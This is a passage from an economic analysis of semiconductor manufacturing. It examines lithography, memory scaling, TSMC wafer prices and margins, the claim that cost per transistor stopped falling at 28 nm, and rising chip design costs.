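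To print lines 50 nm apart with such a machine, a manufacturer can split the pattern between two masks, each with lines 100 nm apart, and coat, expose and etch the wafer twice. Another method, self-aligned double patterning, needs one main exposure. The factory deposits material along both sides of each printed line and then removes the line, leaving two lines in place of one. Intel used this method at 14 nm. Both methods add several rounds of deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection to a single layer. Separate exposures must also line up to within a few nanometres, so they can reduce yield as well as raise the cost of the wafer.

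Holt credited repeated patterning, along with fin-shaped transistors, with increasing density faster than the historical rate. In his account, these gains outweighed the rise in wafer cost.

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. The first production machines, with a numerical aperture of 0.33, have a minimum pitch of about 20 nm. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. The industry had planned to introduce EUV at the 65 nm node, in the mid-2000s, but volume production began only around 2019. Manufacturers used repeated patterning largely as a stopgap until EUV was ready.

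EUV reversed some of the added complexity. According to SemiWiki, TSMC's 5 nm process, N5, used EUV on more than ten layers, each of which replaced at least three exposures with the older light. Cutress (2019) reported in *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* that N5 took fewer steps in total than the 7 nm process before it, although it packed logic 1.84 times as densely. TSMC also refined its 7 nm process into N6, which used EUV to reduce the number of mask layers. In its 2019 annual report, TSMC stated that N6 could achieve better yields and shorter production times for the same products, with logic about 18 percent denser. Fewer steps didn't necessarily make wafers cheaper, since each EUV machine cost well over $100 million.

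EUV let chipmakers avoid repeated patterning for about one node. Some patterns in N3B, the first version of TSMC's 3 nm process, were too fine for a single EUV exposure, so repeated patterning returned, this time on the most expensive machines in the factory. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) estimates that N3B had 25 EUV layers, nearly 80 percent more than N5.

TSMC then offered most customers a different version, N3E, which went back to single exposures on three critical layers. This brought the estimated total down to 19 but also gave up some of the density gain, according to James in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*. TSMC evidently judged that the last few percent of density cost more than they were worth.

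WikiChip Fuse infers that an N3E wafer costs 36 percent more than an N5 wafer because N3E has about 36 percent more EUV layers. This estimate is probably too high, because a modern process has around a thousand steps, and the inference works only if the cost of everything else rises as fast as the number of EUV layers.

### Factories and masks

The factory has become a large part of the cost of each wafer. Patel and Ahmad (2022) put TSMC's planned investment in the first two phases of its Arizona site, for 5 nm and 3 nm chips, at $40 billion. Suppose a $20 billion factory processes 25,000 wafers a month. Recovering the investment over five years adds about $13,300 to the cost of each wafer, and recovering it over ten years adds about $6,700. If the factory processes only half as many wafers, both figures double.

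A factory that has already paid for itself can therefore make wafers very cheaply. Flamm calls the revival of old 200 mm factories historically unprecedented, and analysts expected their capacity to grow by almost 20 percent by 2020. Comparing a new node with the previous one in the same year exaggerates how much the new technology costs. In its first year, the new node carries the full cost of new machines and its yield is still immature, while the older node may by then run on equipment its owner has written off. It is fairer to compare nodes at the same age.

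Masks have risen in price even faster than wafers. According to Flamm, a full set of masks cost $450,000 to $700,000 at 130 nm, when processing a wafer cost $2,500 to $4,000. At 14 nm, a set cost $10 million to $18 million, and he estimates that processing a wafer cost $6,225 to $9,960. If a company makes 5,000 wafers from each set, masks add $90 to $140 per wafer at 130 nm and $2,000 to $3,600 at 14 nm. If it makes 50,000, the 14 nm figure falls to $200 to $360. Mask costs, like design costs, therefore matter most for products that sell in small numbers and little for the best-selling chips.

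### Why each node adds fewer transistors

In N3E, a "3 nm" process, neighbouring gates are 48 nm apart, only 6 percent closer than in N5. Logic still became about 1.6 times as dense, mostly because engineers found more compact layouts for cells, the standard blocks of logic that designers assemble into circuits. One way to shrink a cell is to build its transistors with fewer fins, and N3E lets designers mix cells that use one, two or three fins per transistor. Reducing the number of fins is a one-off gain, because a fin-shaped transistor needs at least one.

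Density also depends on which cells the designer uses. WikiChip Fuse calculates about 216 million transistors per mm² for N3E's dense cells and 124 million for its tallest, fastest ones. A cost per transistor based on the dense cells would be 43 percent too low for a chip made entirely of the tallest ones.

On-chip memory has been the worst case. Processors keep data nearby in SRAM (static random-access memory), which typically uses six transistors to hold one bit. Some of these transistors keep each other switched on or off, so small differences between them can make the cell lose its bit. Memory cells already have very tight layouts, and James points out that the layout techniques that recovered some of N3E's lost density did nothing for SRAM.

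Intel's 14 nm memory cell measured about 0.05 square micrometres (µm²), and TSMC's N5 cell, which went into production in 2020, measured 0.021 µm². Memory cells have barely shrunk since. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reports 0.0199 µm² for N3B and no change from N5 for N3E. TSMC's *Memory*, a collection of its research abstracts, also gives 0.021 µm² for N2.

N2 did fit about 10 percent more memory into a given area. LaPedus explains in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* that the new gate-all-around transistors have a higher ratio of on-current to off-current, so TSMC could attach more cells to each shared wire and use less space for the surrounding circuits.

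TSMC's cell is due to shrink again with A14 in 2028, to less than 0.017 µm², according to 凤凰网's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026). That would make it at least 19 percent smaller than the cell in N5, which came eight years earlier. Intel's cells used to shrink to between 0.5 and 0.6 times their previous area at each node. At that rate, TSMC's cell would have shrunk to below 0.005 µm² in three nodes.

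Memory takes up a growing share of the chip because logic has shrunk more than memory has. In a hypothetical WikiChip Fuse design with ten billion transistors, 40 percent of them in memory, memory fills 17.6 percent of the chip at TSMC's 16 nm node, 22.5 percent at N5 and nearly 30 percent at N3. AI chips that depend on large amounts of SRAM face this problem sooner than most.

**Analogue circuits**, which handle continuously varying signals, are also hard to shrink. They send data off the chip, regulate voltages and measure temperature, and their size depends heavily on how much current they must carry and how much noise they can tolerate. WikiChip Fuse describes their density as essentially unchanged in N3E. However, Holt reports that Intel greatly reduced analogue area at 22 nm and 14 nm, and that designers had gradually moved some analogue functions into digital logic.

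Wiring limits how much even logic can shrink, because more transistors need more connections, which take up room. Flamm gives this as the main reason why Intel's average area per transistor fell by 38 percent at each node from 130 nm to 22 nm, rather than the textbook 50 percent. He finds it odd that the figure is identical for five nodes in a row and suspects that Intel reported a long-run trend instead of measurements.

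TSMC's "chip density" figures partly account for this. They are for a mixed chip with 50 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM and 20 percent analogue circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology*. If those are shares of area at the older node and only the logic shrinks, making the logic 1.6 times as dense makes the whole chip 1.23 times as dense, and no increase in logic density could more than double the density of the chip.

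The table applies the break-even rule to recent nodes. The logic gain for N5 comes from TSMC's *Logic*, and the memory gain comes from SemiWiki. The whole-chip figures for N5 and N3E are calculated from the same mix, with analogue circuits unchanged. The other whole-chip figures are TSMC's own. Those for A16, the version of N2 with power wires on the back of the wafer, come from VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026).

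| Step | Logic density | Memory density | Whole-chip density | Break-even rise in wafer cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm to N5 | 1.84× | 1.35× | 1.44× | 44% |
| N5 to N3E | 1.6× | 1.0× | 1.23× | 23% |
| 3 nm to N2 | – | 1.1× | over 1.15× | about 15% |
| N2P to A16 | – | – | 1.08–1.10× | 8–10% |
| N2 to A14 | over 1.2× | over 1.2× (cell only) | about 1.2× | about 20% |

A typical node of the 1980s or 2000s raised the cost of processing a given area by 14 to 18 percent. An increase that size would have used up nearly all of the saving at N2, even if EUV machines and repeated patterning had never made wafers more expensive. The loss of density gains accounts for at least as much of the stall in cost per transistor as the price of wafers does, though public discussion tends to concentrate on wafer prices.

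### Which causes could go away

The cost of equipment is the easiest to imagine falling, because engineers learn to run machines more productively and owners write off the purchase price over time. This makes chips cheaper to produce at a node as it ages, but it does less to narrow the cost gap between one node and the next, because each new node tends to need newer machines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines, so their price also includes whatever profit it can make without a direct rival.

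A machine's wavelength and aperture set a physical limit on pitch that practice can't overcome, but research can change either one. EUV shortened the wavelength, and ASML now sells EUV machines with an aperture of 0.55, which lowers the minimum pitch to about 12 nm at a considerably higher price per machine. The number of exposures per layer therefore rises as patterns shrink, falls when a new kind of machine arrives, and then rises again. A trend fitted to the years from 2012 to 2018 would include a rise without the fall that followed, and would make the returns to chip research look worse than they were over the whole cycle. An optimistic reading of the cycle is also problematic, because EUV arrived more than a decade late, after enormous expense, and its users were paying for double exposures again one node later.

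Memory is harder to classify. A14's smaller memory cell shows that 0.021 µm² was not the physical minimum, and the Belgian research centre Imec has presented a design for a hypothetical later node with about twice the memory density of 2022. But nobody has shown a return to the old rate of shrinking.

Designers can also avoid part of the problem by putting memory and analogue circuits on a separate die made at an older, cheaper node and joining it to the logic die in one package. Patel and Ahmad expected the cost of 3 nm manufacturing to speed up the move to separate dies, and A14 will support connections spaced only 4.5 micrometres apart between stacked chips. A logic-only die gets the full 1.6-fold density gain from N5 to N3E, so its break-even rise in wafer cost is 60 percent, compared with 23 percent for a mixed die. The extra cost of the more complicated package reduces that advantage.

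## Whether cost per transistor really stopped falling at 28 nm

People who say that transistors stopped getting cheaper at 28 nm may be referring to what a foundry spends to make a transistor, what it charges for one, or the customer's whole bill, which also includes masks and design work. These amounts can move in different directions. A foundry with few rivals can raise its prices while its costs fall, and a chip that sells in small numbers can get more expensive even if wafers don't. Foundries keep their wafer costs and most of their prices secret, so nearly every published figure is an estimate, and its reliability depends on who made it and how.

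### Where the claim came from

In *28 nm*, Zvi Or-Bach (2014) called 28 nm the last node of Moore's law. He wrote that later nodes would fit more transistors on a chip but would not make them cheaper, and that in most cases the same product would cost more to make. Or-Bach runs MonolithIC 3D, which develops ways to stack circuits in layers, and stacking is easier to sell if shrinking transistors no longer saves money.

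Much of Or-Bach's evidence came from others. In *Moore's Law did indeed stop at 28nm* (2016), he declared the prediction confirmed, based on a cost table from International Business Strategies (IBS), a Californian consultancy, and a Samsung slide that showed 28 nm as the node with the lowest cost per transistor.

Jones (2015), in *10nm Chips Promise Lower Costs*, recalls that IBS, the firm he founded, projected in March 2012 that a logic gate, a small circuit of a few transistors, would cost more at the 20 nm and 16/14 nm nodes than at earlier ones. His figures come from a model, which he explained in a 2016 article quoted by witeken in *Handel Jones*, a hardware forum thread. Density rises faster than wafer cost, so gates would get cheaper if yields stayed the same. But in his model yields fall as features shrink, and the loss outweighs the gain in density.

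The result therefore depends heavily on assumed yields. If density doubles and wafers cost 40 percent more, the yield has to fall from 80 to 56 percent for the cost of a working transistor to stay level. That can easily happen in a node's first year, but yields usually recover as a factory gains experience.

IBS also changed its estimates more than once. In June 2015 Jones expected 10 nm to break the pattern and lower the cost per gate. Two months later, his *Semiconductor Industry from 2015 to 2025* made that saving conditional on high yields. By September 2016 the firm's table again showed gate costs rising with each generation of fin-shaped transistors. The 2015 paper also predicted two or three factories using 450 mm wafers by 2022 or 2023, and little use of 5 nm chips in smartphones unless wafers became much cheaper. No such factory opened, and Apple put 5 nm chips in its phones in 2020.

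Jones also favoured a competing technology called FD-SOI, which builds flat transistors on a thin film of silicon over an insulator. In *20nm Dilemma Explained*, Jones (2014) recommended it as the best choice at 28 nm and 20 nm, and estimated that a 20 nm die would cost 13 percent less with it than with the standard process. Two years later he estimated that FD-SOI gates cost 16.8 percent less than gates made with fin-shaped transistors (Design & Reuse, 2016). IBS presented its 2016 cost table at an FD-SOI industry event. The nodes that looked expensive in these figures were the ones FD-SOI competed with, though this doesn't show that the figures were wrong.

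All the graphs showing costs going the wrong way stemmed from a single IBS report, according to Greg Yeric of ARM, which licenses processor designs. He said this in December 2015 at the International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM), a leading conference on transistor research, as McLellan (2016) reports in *Moore's Law at 50*. Even the rising chart that Flamm reprints is probably from IBS, since it is credited to a Jones and includes a projection for 10 nm. Yeric's observation is the most damaging one about this evidence, because similar charts in a dozen presentations may amount to one estimate.

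Yeric's chart showed costs still falling at a healthy rate for a product that sells 100 million units, but much more slowly for one that sells 300,000. ARM and Cadence, the design-software company that published McLellan's article, both benefit when customers move to new nodes. But Yeric's distinction between high-volume and low-volume products explains much of the disagreement. Flamm points out that charts like IBS's probably include the customer's design and mask costs, while a 2015 chart from the foundry GlobalFoundries probably covers only processing.

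### Evidence that doesn't depend on IBS

Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom also complained publicly that their manufacturing costs at foundries were falling more slowly or had stopped falling. Customers have an obvious reason to complain about prices, but Nvidia and AMD acted on their complaints. They skipped the 20 nm node and waited from 2011 to 2016 to move their graphics chips off 28 nm. Cost may not have been the only reason, since Jones also describes 20 nm transistors as leakier than those at 28 nm.

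In 2015, Samsung's director of foundry marketing said that cost per transistor had increased at 14 nm and would keep increasing, according to the 2021 version of Flamm's study. This statement is harder to dismiss because Samsung was selling 14 nm wafers at the time and had little to gain from making it. GlobalFoundries decided to skip 10 nm because it expected another disappointment like 20 nm.

The best-known later evidence comes from Milind Shah, Google's head of chip packaging according to TechSpot's *Google manager claims Moore's Law has been dead for 10 years*. In a short course at IEDM in 2023, he showed the cost of 100 million gates at each node relative to 28 nm. According to his slide, the usual reduction to 0.7 times the previous cost had "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat gen over gen". Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes the line on his chart as flat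 or even rising.

Google designs its own AI chips and pays others to make them, so Shah was in a good position to know. But the published accounts don't give the source of his figures, and they disagree about whether he measured cost (Tom's Hardware) or price (TechSpot). The foundry's price is the cost to a customer like Google, so his chart is good evidence that buyers stopped getting cheaper gates, but weaker evidence about what foundries spent. Or-Bach publicised the slide as validation of his own claim, and packaging specialists like Shah also have some professional interest in alternatives to shrinking transistors.

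Smaller buyers had a similar experience. Eben Upton, who heads the company behind the cheap Raspberry Pi computers, said in 2019 that transistors cost the least at 28 nm and probably would for the foreseeable future.

### Intel's two histories

The main evidence against a stall came from Intel, which gave its investors one set of figures in 2012 and a very different set in 2015. Flamm read both sets off the company's slides and indexed them so that the 90 nm node equals 100.

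| Node | Cost per transistor, 2012 slide | Cost per transistor, 2015 slide |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 100 | 100 |
| 65 nm | 49 | 71 |
| 45 nm | 28 | 50 |
| 32 nm | 18 | 36 |
| 22 nm | 11 | 26 |
| 14 nm | – | 16 |
| 10 nm (projected) | – | 9 |

The figures on Intel's 2012 slide suggest a slowdown, with costs falling by about 30 percent a year until 45 nm and by about 18 percent a year afterwards. Those on its 2015 slide suggest that the decline sped up, from 12 to 18 percent a year up to 22 nm to 19 percent a year at 14 nm. Much of this change arose because Intel reported smaller declines for older chips in 2015 than it had in 2012. Flamm suspects that the company switched from the density of actual chips to a theoretical density that leaves out the space designers need for wiring.

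Neither version shows a stall in cost per transistor. Even on the less favorable slide, a transistor at 14 nm cost 38 percent less than one at 22 nm. Holt told engineers in 2016 that cost per transistor was still falling at its historical rate. Intel was then telling shareholders that its manufacturing lead was worth paying for, so it had at least as strong an interest in showing that costs were falling as Or-Bach had in showing that they were rising.

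Both sides could be right about their own products. Intel shipped 100 million processors in one quarter of 2014, and one of its designs, with one set of masks, could be the basis for scores of models. Intel was at the favourable end of Yeric's chart, while many foundry customers were nearer the other end. High volume can't explain Samsung's statement, though, if Samsung was referring to the cost of processing.

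Intel's later delays weaken its claim. In 2015 it projected that a transistor would cost 41 percent less at 10 nm than at 14 nm. Flamm's table converts this to a fall of 21 percent a year, which assumes the usual interval of a little over two years. The gap was actually about five years, which reduces the projected fall to 10 percent a year. Intel blamed the delay mainly on yields that were slow to improve, so it probably didn't reach the projected cost straight away. Its claim may have been true of each node but misleading about the yearly trend.

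### What price indexes add

Prices are easier to observe than costs. Flamm estimates that the old pace of Moore's law would have cut transistor costs by 20 to 30 percent a year. In a competitive market, prices should have fallen at least that fast.

The Bank of Korea's export price index for DRAM, the main working memory of computers, fell 38 percent a year from 2005 to the end of 2011, then rose 2 percent a year over the next five years. This timing fits well with the claim that cost per transistor stopped falling at 28 nm. However, by 2011 three companies made between 80 and 90 percent of the world's DRAM, so weaker competition may also have kept prices up.

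A quality-adjusted index of foundry wafer prices by Byrne, Kovak and Michaels (2017) would be more relevant, but its data end in 2010. The index fell 16 percent in 2005 and 8 percent in 2010, so the decline in foundry prices was slowing before 28 nm wafers were sold in any quantity. This makes a sharp break at that node less plausible.

The longest dispute is over Intel's processors. New models differ from old ones, so an economist has to separate a change in price from a change in quality. A matched-model index follows the price of the same model from one date to the next. A hedonic index instead estimates what buyers pay for each feature, with an equation such as

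$$\ln(\text{price}) = a + d_t + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + \dots$$

where the x's are features such as clock speed, number of cores and power use. The term d<sub>t</sub> captures how much the price of a chip with the same features changed between the two dates.

Flamm collected two decades of Intel's list prices for desktop processors and built both kinds of index. The table compares his hedonic index from the 2018 paper with the US government's producer price index.

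| Period | Flamm's hedonic index, yearly change | Government index, yearly change |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2001 | −73% | −58% |
| 2001–2004 | −50% | −47% |
| 2004–2006 | −14% | −25% |
| 2006–2009 | −37% | −29% |
| 2009–2010 | −14% | −23% |
| 2010–2014 | −3% | −4% |

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2015) reached the opposite conclusion from the same kind of list prices. They argued that by 2006 Intel had stopped cutting the list prices of its older chips and was giving selected customers private discounts instead. An index that follows each model's list price would then show almost no decline, even if every new chip offered far more for the same money. They therefore kept only recently introduced models, compared adjacent years, and measured quality by a benchmark score and power use. By this method, prices fell about 40 percent a year in both 2000–08 and 2008–12.

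Flamm used retail prices to test the argument about discounts. If older chips had started to sell well below their list prices after 2006, retail prices should have diverged from list prices. He found no such change in 1,580 monthly observations of 163 processors. He also found that Intel was still changing 35 to 40 percent of its desktop list prices in some updates in 2008 and 2009. He concluded that the rival result came mainly from using benchmark scores instead of a fuller set of chip features.

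His test is good but indirect. Large computer makers bought most of Intel's chips on confidential terms, and his retail data end in January 2011, just as his index begins its slowest period. So nobody outside Intel can rule out larger discounts after that date.

The price of processor performance is weak evidence about whether cost per transistor stopped falling at 28 nm, whichever estimate is right. The price could have fallen 40 percent a year because processor designs improved, even if transistors got no cheaper, or only 3 percent a year because Intel kept the savings from cheaper transistors. Intel began trying hard to raise its profit margins in about 2010, when its rival AMD was weak. If Intel's own cost figures for those years are roughly right, its costs fell several times as fast as Flamm's index of its prices. Flamm allows that higher margins could explain the slow fall in the index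 but thinks, as most engineers do, that manufacturing progress had slowed.

### What TSMC's customers pay

Reported wafer prices allow a more direct check. For older nodes, Live in the Future's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Cost $30,000 Each* (2026) collects estimates of $3,000 per wafer at 28 nm, $10,000 at 7 nm and $16,000 at 5 nm. The web article is unsigned and says none of the prices come from TSMC, so they are rough guides at best.

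Reported prices for a 3 nm wafer differ by about a third. TrendForce, a market-research firm, relayed one report of about $20,000, with 2 nm at $30,000 or more, and another of $25,000 to $27,000, with 2 nm at roughly $30,000. 董's *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？* (August 2026) agrees with the second report, giving a starting price of $30,000 for N2, TSMC's first 2 nm process, which is 10 to 20 percent above its price for 3 nm. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* mentions a rumoured $45,000 for A16.

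The next table converts these to prices per transistor, assuming 65,000 mm² of usable area and an 80 percent yield at every node. The first three densities come from large Nvidia chips: a 2012 graphics chip with 7.1 billion transistors on about 550 mm², the 2020 A100 and the 2022 H100. The others come from applying the whole-chip gains given earlier for TSMC's nodes to the H100's density.

| Node | Price per wafer | Transistors per mm² | Price per billion transistors |
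|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | $3,000 | 13 million | $4.44 |
| 7 nm | $10,000 | 66 million | $2.91 |
| 5 nm | $16,000 | 98 million | $3.14 |
| 3 nm, lower report | $20,000 | 121 million | $3.19 |
| 3 nm, higher report | $26,000 | 121 million | $4.15 |
| 2 nm (N2) | $30,000 | 139 million | $4.16 |
| A16 | $45,000 | 151 million | $5.73 |

On these figures, the price of a transistor fell by about a third between 28 nm and 7 nm, or roughly 5 percent a year, compared with the old rate of 20 to 30 percent. It then rose, and by N2 it was almost back at the 28 nm level. But US consumer prices have risen by roughly 40 percent since 2012, so an N2 transistor is still about a third cheaper in real terms. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* notes that inflation of 4 percent a year adds 8.2 percent over two years, more than enough to cancel out a 7 percent gain in density.

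N2 raised the cost per transistor by 30 percent over 3 nm if the lower reported price for 3 nm is correct, but did not raise it if the higher one is.

The choice of density matters even more. Live in the Future calculates the price per transistor from the highest density each process allows, and finds that it falls at every node from 28 nm to 3 nm, then rises 22 percent at 2 nm. Its text nevertheless dates the reversal to 28 nm. Real chips fall further short of the maximum density at recent nodes because memory and analogue circuits have hardly shrunk, so this method understates the price per transistor at those nodes.

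Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, models a large AI chip and finds a steeper rise, from about $5.40 per billion transistors at N5 to about $11 at A16, after a period of nearly flat costs. His estimates are higher than those in the table partly because very large dies lose more of the wafer to defects. He is more confident about the direction than about the exact figures. He calls the result a manufacturing cost, but it includes the foundry's profit because his inputs include wafer prices.

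### How much of the price is profit

TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, reached a record 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Live in the Future. It was about 48 percent in 2012 and 53 percent in 2020. Production costs therefore accounted for about $52 of every $100 customers paid for wafers in 2012, and about $32 in 2026.

TSMC's margin on N2 must be below its overall average, since N2 brought in only 3 percent of wafer revenue that quarter and its factories are new. Bajarin estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month costs $28 billion to $30 billion at N2 and A16, up from $16 billion at N5. Spread over five years, that is $9,300 to $10,000 per wafer. If TSMC earned its average margin on a $30,000 wafer, it would have about $9,700 for production costs. The factory alone would use up roughly all of that, before materials, power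 or staff.

Suppose instead that N2 earns a 55 percent margin, and that 28 nm and 7 nm earned the company averages for 2012 and 2020. Making a billion transistors would then cost about $2.31 at 28 nm, $1.37 at 7 nm and $1.87 at N2. About 60 percent of the $1.25 price increase from 7 nm to N2 would be extra profit for TSMC. The exact split depends on the guess about N2's margin, but if the 28 nm assumption holds, N2 transistors would be cheaper to make than 28 nm ones at any N2 margin above about 45 percent.

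The rise in production costs since 7 nm is probably real as well. On Bajarin's figures, factory investment per transistor grew by about a quarter to a third between N5 and N2, because investment per wafer grew faster than transistor density. TSMC's pricing can't explain that increase, though the high prices of ASML's machines may explain a little of it.

Recent price rises have much more to do with scarcity. TSMC was making 160,000 to 175,000 3 nm wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026 and still couldn't meet demand, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026). TSMC then raised some 3 nm prices by as much as 15 percent. An increase of that size would bring a $26,000 3 nm wafer close to the price of an N2 wafer and make N2 transistors 13 percent cheaper than 3 nm ones, with no change in how TSMC makes either.

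Further increases are due in 2027. *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) reports planned rises of 5 to 10 percent on advanced nodes, plus a premium of 10 to 15 percent for customers wanting extra capacity for high-performance chips. By November, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) was reporting that Taiwanese chip designers had begun to receive notices of higher prices. 董 expects increases of up to 10 percent even at 28 nm, a process that is fifteen years old and runs largely on equipment TSMC has already paid for. The technology has not become harder, but TSMC had about 73 percent of the world's foundry revenue in early 2026 and could charge more.

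### A slower fall, then higher prices

The data fit a pause in cost per transistor at 20 nm and in the early years of 16/14 nm, followed by a slow decline to about 7 nm, rather than a permanent stall at 28 nm. The customer complaints and Samsung's admission date mostly from that pause. High-volume products did better than this and low-volume ones did worse. After 7 nm, the price per transistor stopped falling and then rose. Production costs probably rose too, but by less.

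This evidence supports a weaker version of the pessimistic argument's first premise. Cost per transistor once fell 20 to 30 percent a year, but the decline slowed to about 5 percent a year and then stopped, at least for now. A slowdown that large is hard to attribute to biased sources, because Nvidia's decision to skip a node, Samsung's statement and the wafer prices are all consistent with it.

Prices since 2020 are much weaker evidence about research. When TSMC keeps more of the price of a wafer as profit, buyers get less computing for their money, and any series based on market prices will show slower progress. But higher profits don't show that improvements have become harder to find, and they could shrink if Samsung or Intel became a serious competitor. Prices in 2026 reflect a shortage of factories, and an economist who fits a trend through them would mistake the effect of that shortage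 for a slowdown in chip research.

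## Rising design costs

The price of a wafer doesn't include the cost of designing the chip, which a company must recover from however many chips it sells. The best-known estimates of design cost rose about tenfold between 28 nm and 5 nm, while reported wafer prices rose about fivefold. People often cite the rise in design cost as further evidence that chip research is in trouble.

### What a design budget pays for

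Design starts with architecture, when engineers decide which functional blocks the chip needs, how large each can be and how data will move between them. They then describe the chip's behaviour in a specialised programming language. According to *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), companies write only 20 to 30 percent of this code specially for a typical modern chip. They license or reuse the rest, such as the code for processor cores and for the controllers that connect a chip to its memory.

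Verification means checking, before manufacturing, that a chip design does what it should. Wong and colleagues say it takes up to 70 percent of total project effort. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 engineers, found that it takes roughly half of project time. Engineers simulate the design on millions of random inputs, and for some critical parts they prove mathematically that an error can't occur. They check so thoroughly because fixing a bug after manufacturing may require new masks and several more months, whereas a software company can fix one with an update.

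In physical design, software turns the code into a layout by translating it into logic gates, placing them on the die and routing the wires between them. If a signal arrives too late for the intended clock speed, engineers may have to change the code. The company then sends the finished layout to the foundry, a step called tape-out, and pays for a set of masks. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* (2022) put the price of a set at just over $1 million at 28 nm, more than $10 million at 7 nm and close to $40 million at 3 nm. The budget usually also covers software, such as the drivers that let programs use the chip.

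Few chips work well enough to sell on the first attempt. In the Siemens survey, only 5 percent of respondents working on custom chips said their first version was good enough for production, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. Intel had gone through 12 versions of its Sapphire Rapids server processor by mid-2022 and was still finding problems. A revision usually replaces only some of the masks, so for a company as large as Intel, the delay does more harm than the cost of the revision.

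### The IBS estimates

Most published figures for design cost come from IBS, a consultancy whose estimates were also the basis for much of the early evidence that cost per transistor stalled at 28 nm. IBS estimates that a fairly large 2 nm chip costs $725 million to design, including $314 million for software and $154 million for verification (Shilov, *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*).

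*Cost Allocation in Semiconductor Chip Production* (2022), the component supplier VBsemi's summary of a slide from the chip designer Marvell, lists design costs going back to 28 nm. The slide's 2 nm figure is almost identical to IBS's, so Marvell probably took the whole series from IBS. The table also divides each budget by each of two sales volumes.

| Node | Estimated design cost | Per chip, 100,000 sold | Per chip, 5 million sold |
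|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | $42.8 million | $428 | $9 |
| 7 nm | $249 million | $2,490 | $50 |
| 5 nm | $449 million | $4,490 | $90 |
| 3 nm | $581 million | $5,810 | $116 |
| 2 nm | $724 million | $7,240 | $145 |

IBS also gave higher estimates in a 2023 presentation cited by Synopsys, which sells chip-design software. IBS put design cost at $297.8 million for 7 nm and $542.2 million for 5 nm, each about 20 percent above the Marvell series.

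Shilov points out that these estimates are for a company with no existing designs that builds a large chip from scratch, without AI-assisted tools. Such a company is unusual, because start-ups license what they can and established companies already own blocks and code that work. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reported that several start-ups had each created a 7 nm chip for $50 million to $75 million, including all software, design and tape-out costs. That is between a sixth and a third of what IBS estimates for the node.

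Actual budgets can also be far higher. In Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs Cost Around $30K-$40K*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the research and development budget for the Blackwell generation of AI chips at "probably something like" $10 billion. That figure covers a whole generation, so it isn't directly comparable with a start-up's budget for one chip. Semico, another market-research firm, advises readers of any design-cost chart to ask how many programmers the estimate is based on, how much code they reused and whether it includes maintenance over the product's life. Software makes up 43 percent of the IBS figure for 2 nm, so the answers could change the total a great deal.

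Judging by Nvidia's large chips, a 5 nm die holds about 7.5 times as many transistors as a 28 nm die of the same size. If the Marvell series compares dies of equal size, design cost per transistor rose by about 40 percent between the two nodes, and most of the tenfold increase in design cost came from designing more transistors. Automation used to keep such growth affordable, but it has fallen behind. Wong and colleagues estimate that chip complexity grows roughly 50 percent a year and design productivity about 20 percent, which implies that the effort per design rises by 25 percent a year.

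According to Hutcheson's *Design Costs too high?*, people have been predicting since the 1970s that design costs would destroy the semiconductor industry.

### The same budget over few chips or many

Suppose a company sells a chip with two billion transistors, made at 28 nm. At the estimated prices given earlier, $4.44 per billion transistors at 28 nm and $2.91 at 7 nm, moving to 7 nm would save about $3 per chip. The company would save about $300,000 on 100,000 chips, but it would have to sell about three million to pay for a 7 nm mask set. If the move also added $200 million in design costs, roughly the gap between the two nodes in the Marvell series, the company would have to sell about 65 million chips to break even.

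A low-volume product can be cheapest at 28 nm even though transistors cost less at 7 nm. Or-Bach observed in 2016 that most designs were staying at 28 nm or older nodes while a few products moved to newer ones. SemiAnalysis argued in 2022 that cost per transistor was still falling at 5 nm and 3 nm, but only for companies that bought wafers in large volumes. Smaller companies may also struggle to split a product into several dies. Tom's Hardware notes that this takes difficult engineering and expensive packaging.

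For leading AI chips, by contrast, design costs are a small share of the price. Nvidia said it had shipped three million Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI estimates that each B200, the first main version, cost about $6,400 to produce, and Huang gave its price as $30,000 to $40,000. Even the higher IBS estimate for a 5 nm design, $542 million, comes to $181 per chip when spread over three million chips, or about half a percent of the price.

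Huang's $10 billion comes to about $3,300 per chip, a more noticeable amount at around a tenth of the price and half the production cost. But the $10 billion covers a whole generation of products, and the cost per chip has kept falling as Nvidia has sold more. Nvidia also had little choice about using a recent node. A Blackwell chip has 208 billion transistors, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia's fastest AI chip ever could cost a rather reasonable $40,000*. At the density of Nvidia's 28 nm chips, those transistors would cover about 16,000 mm², nearly 20 times the area of the largest die a lithography machine can print.

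Rising design costs therefore explain much of why small companies stay on old nodes, but they are weak evidence about the performance per dollar of the chips that AI companies buy in bulk.

### Why design spending is easy to count twice

Much design spending is research spending. Huang called the $10 billion an R&D budget, and measures of research effort based on companies' R&D accounts generally include such spending.

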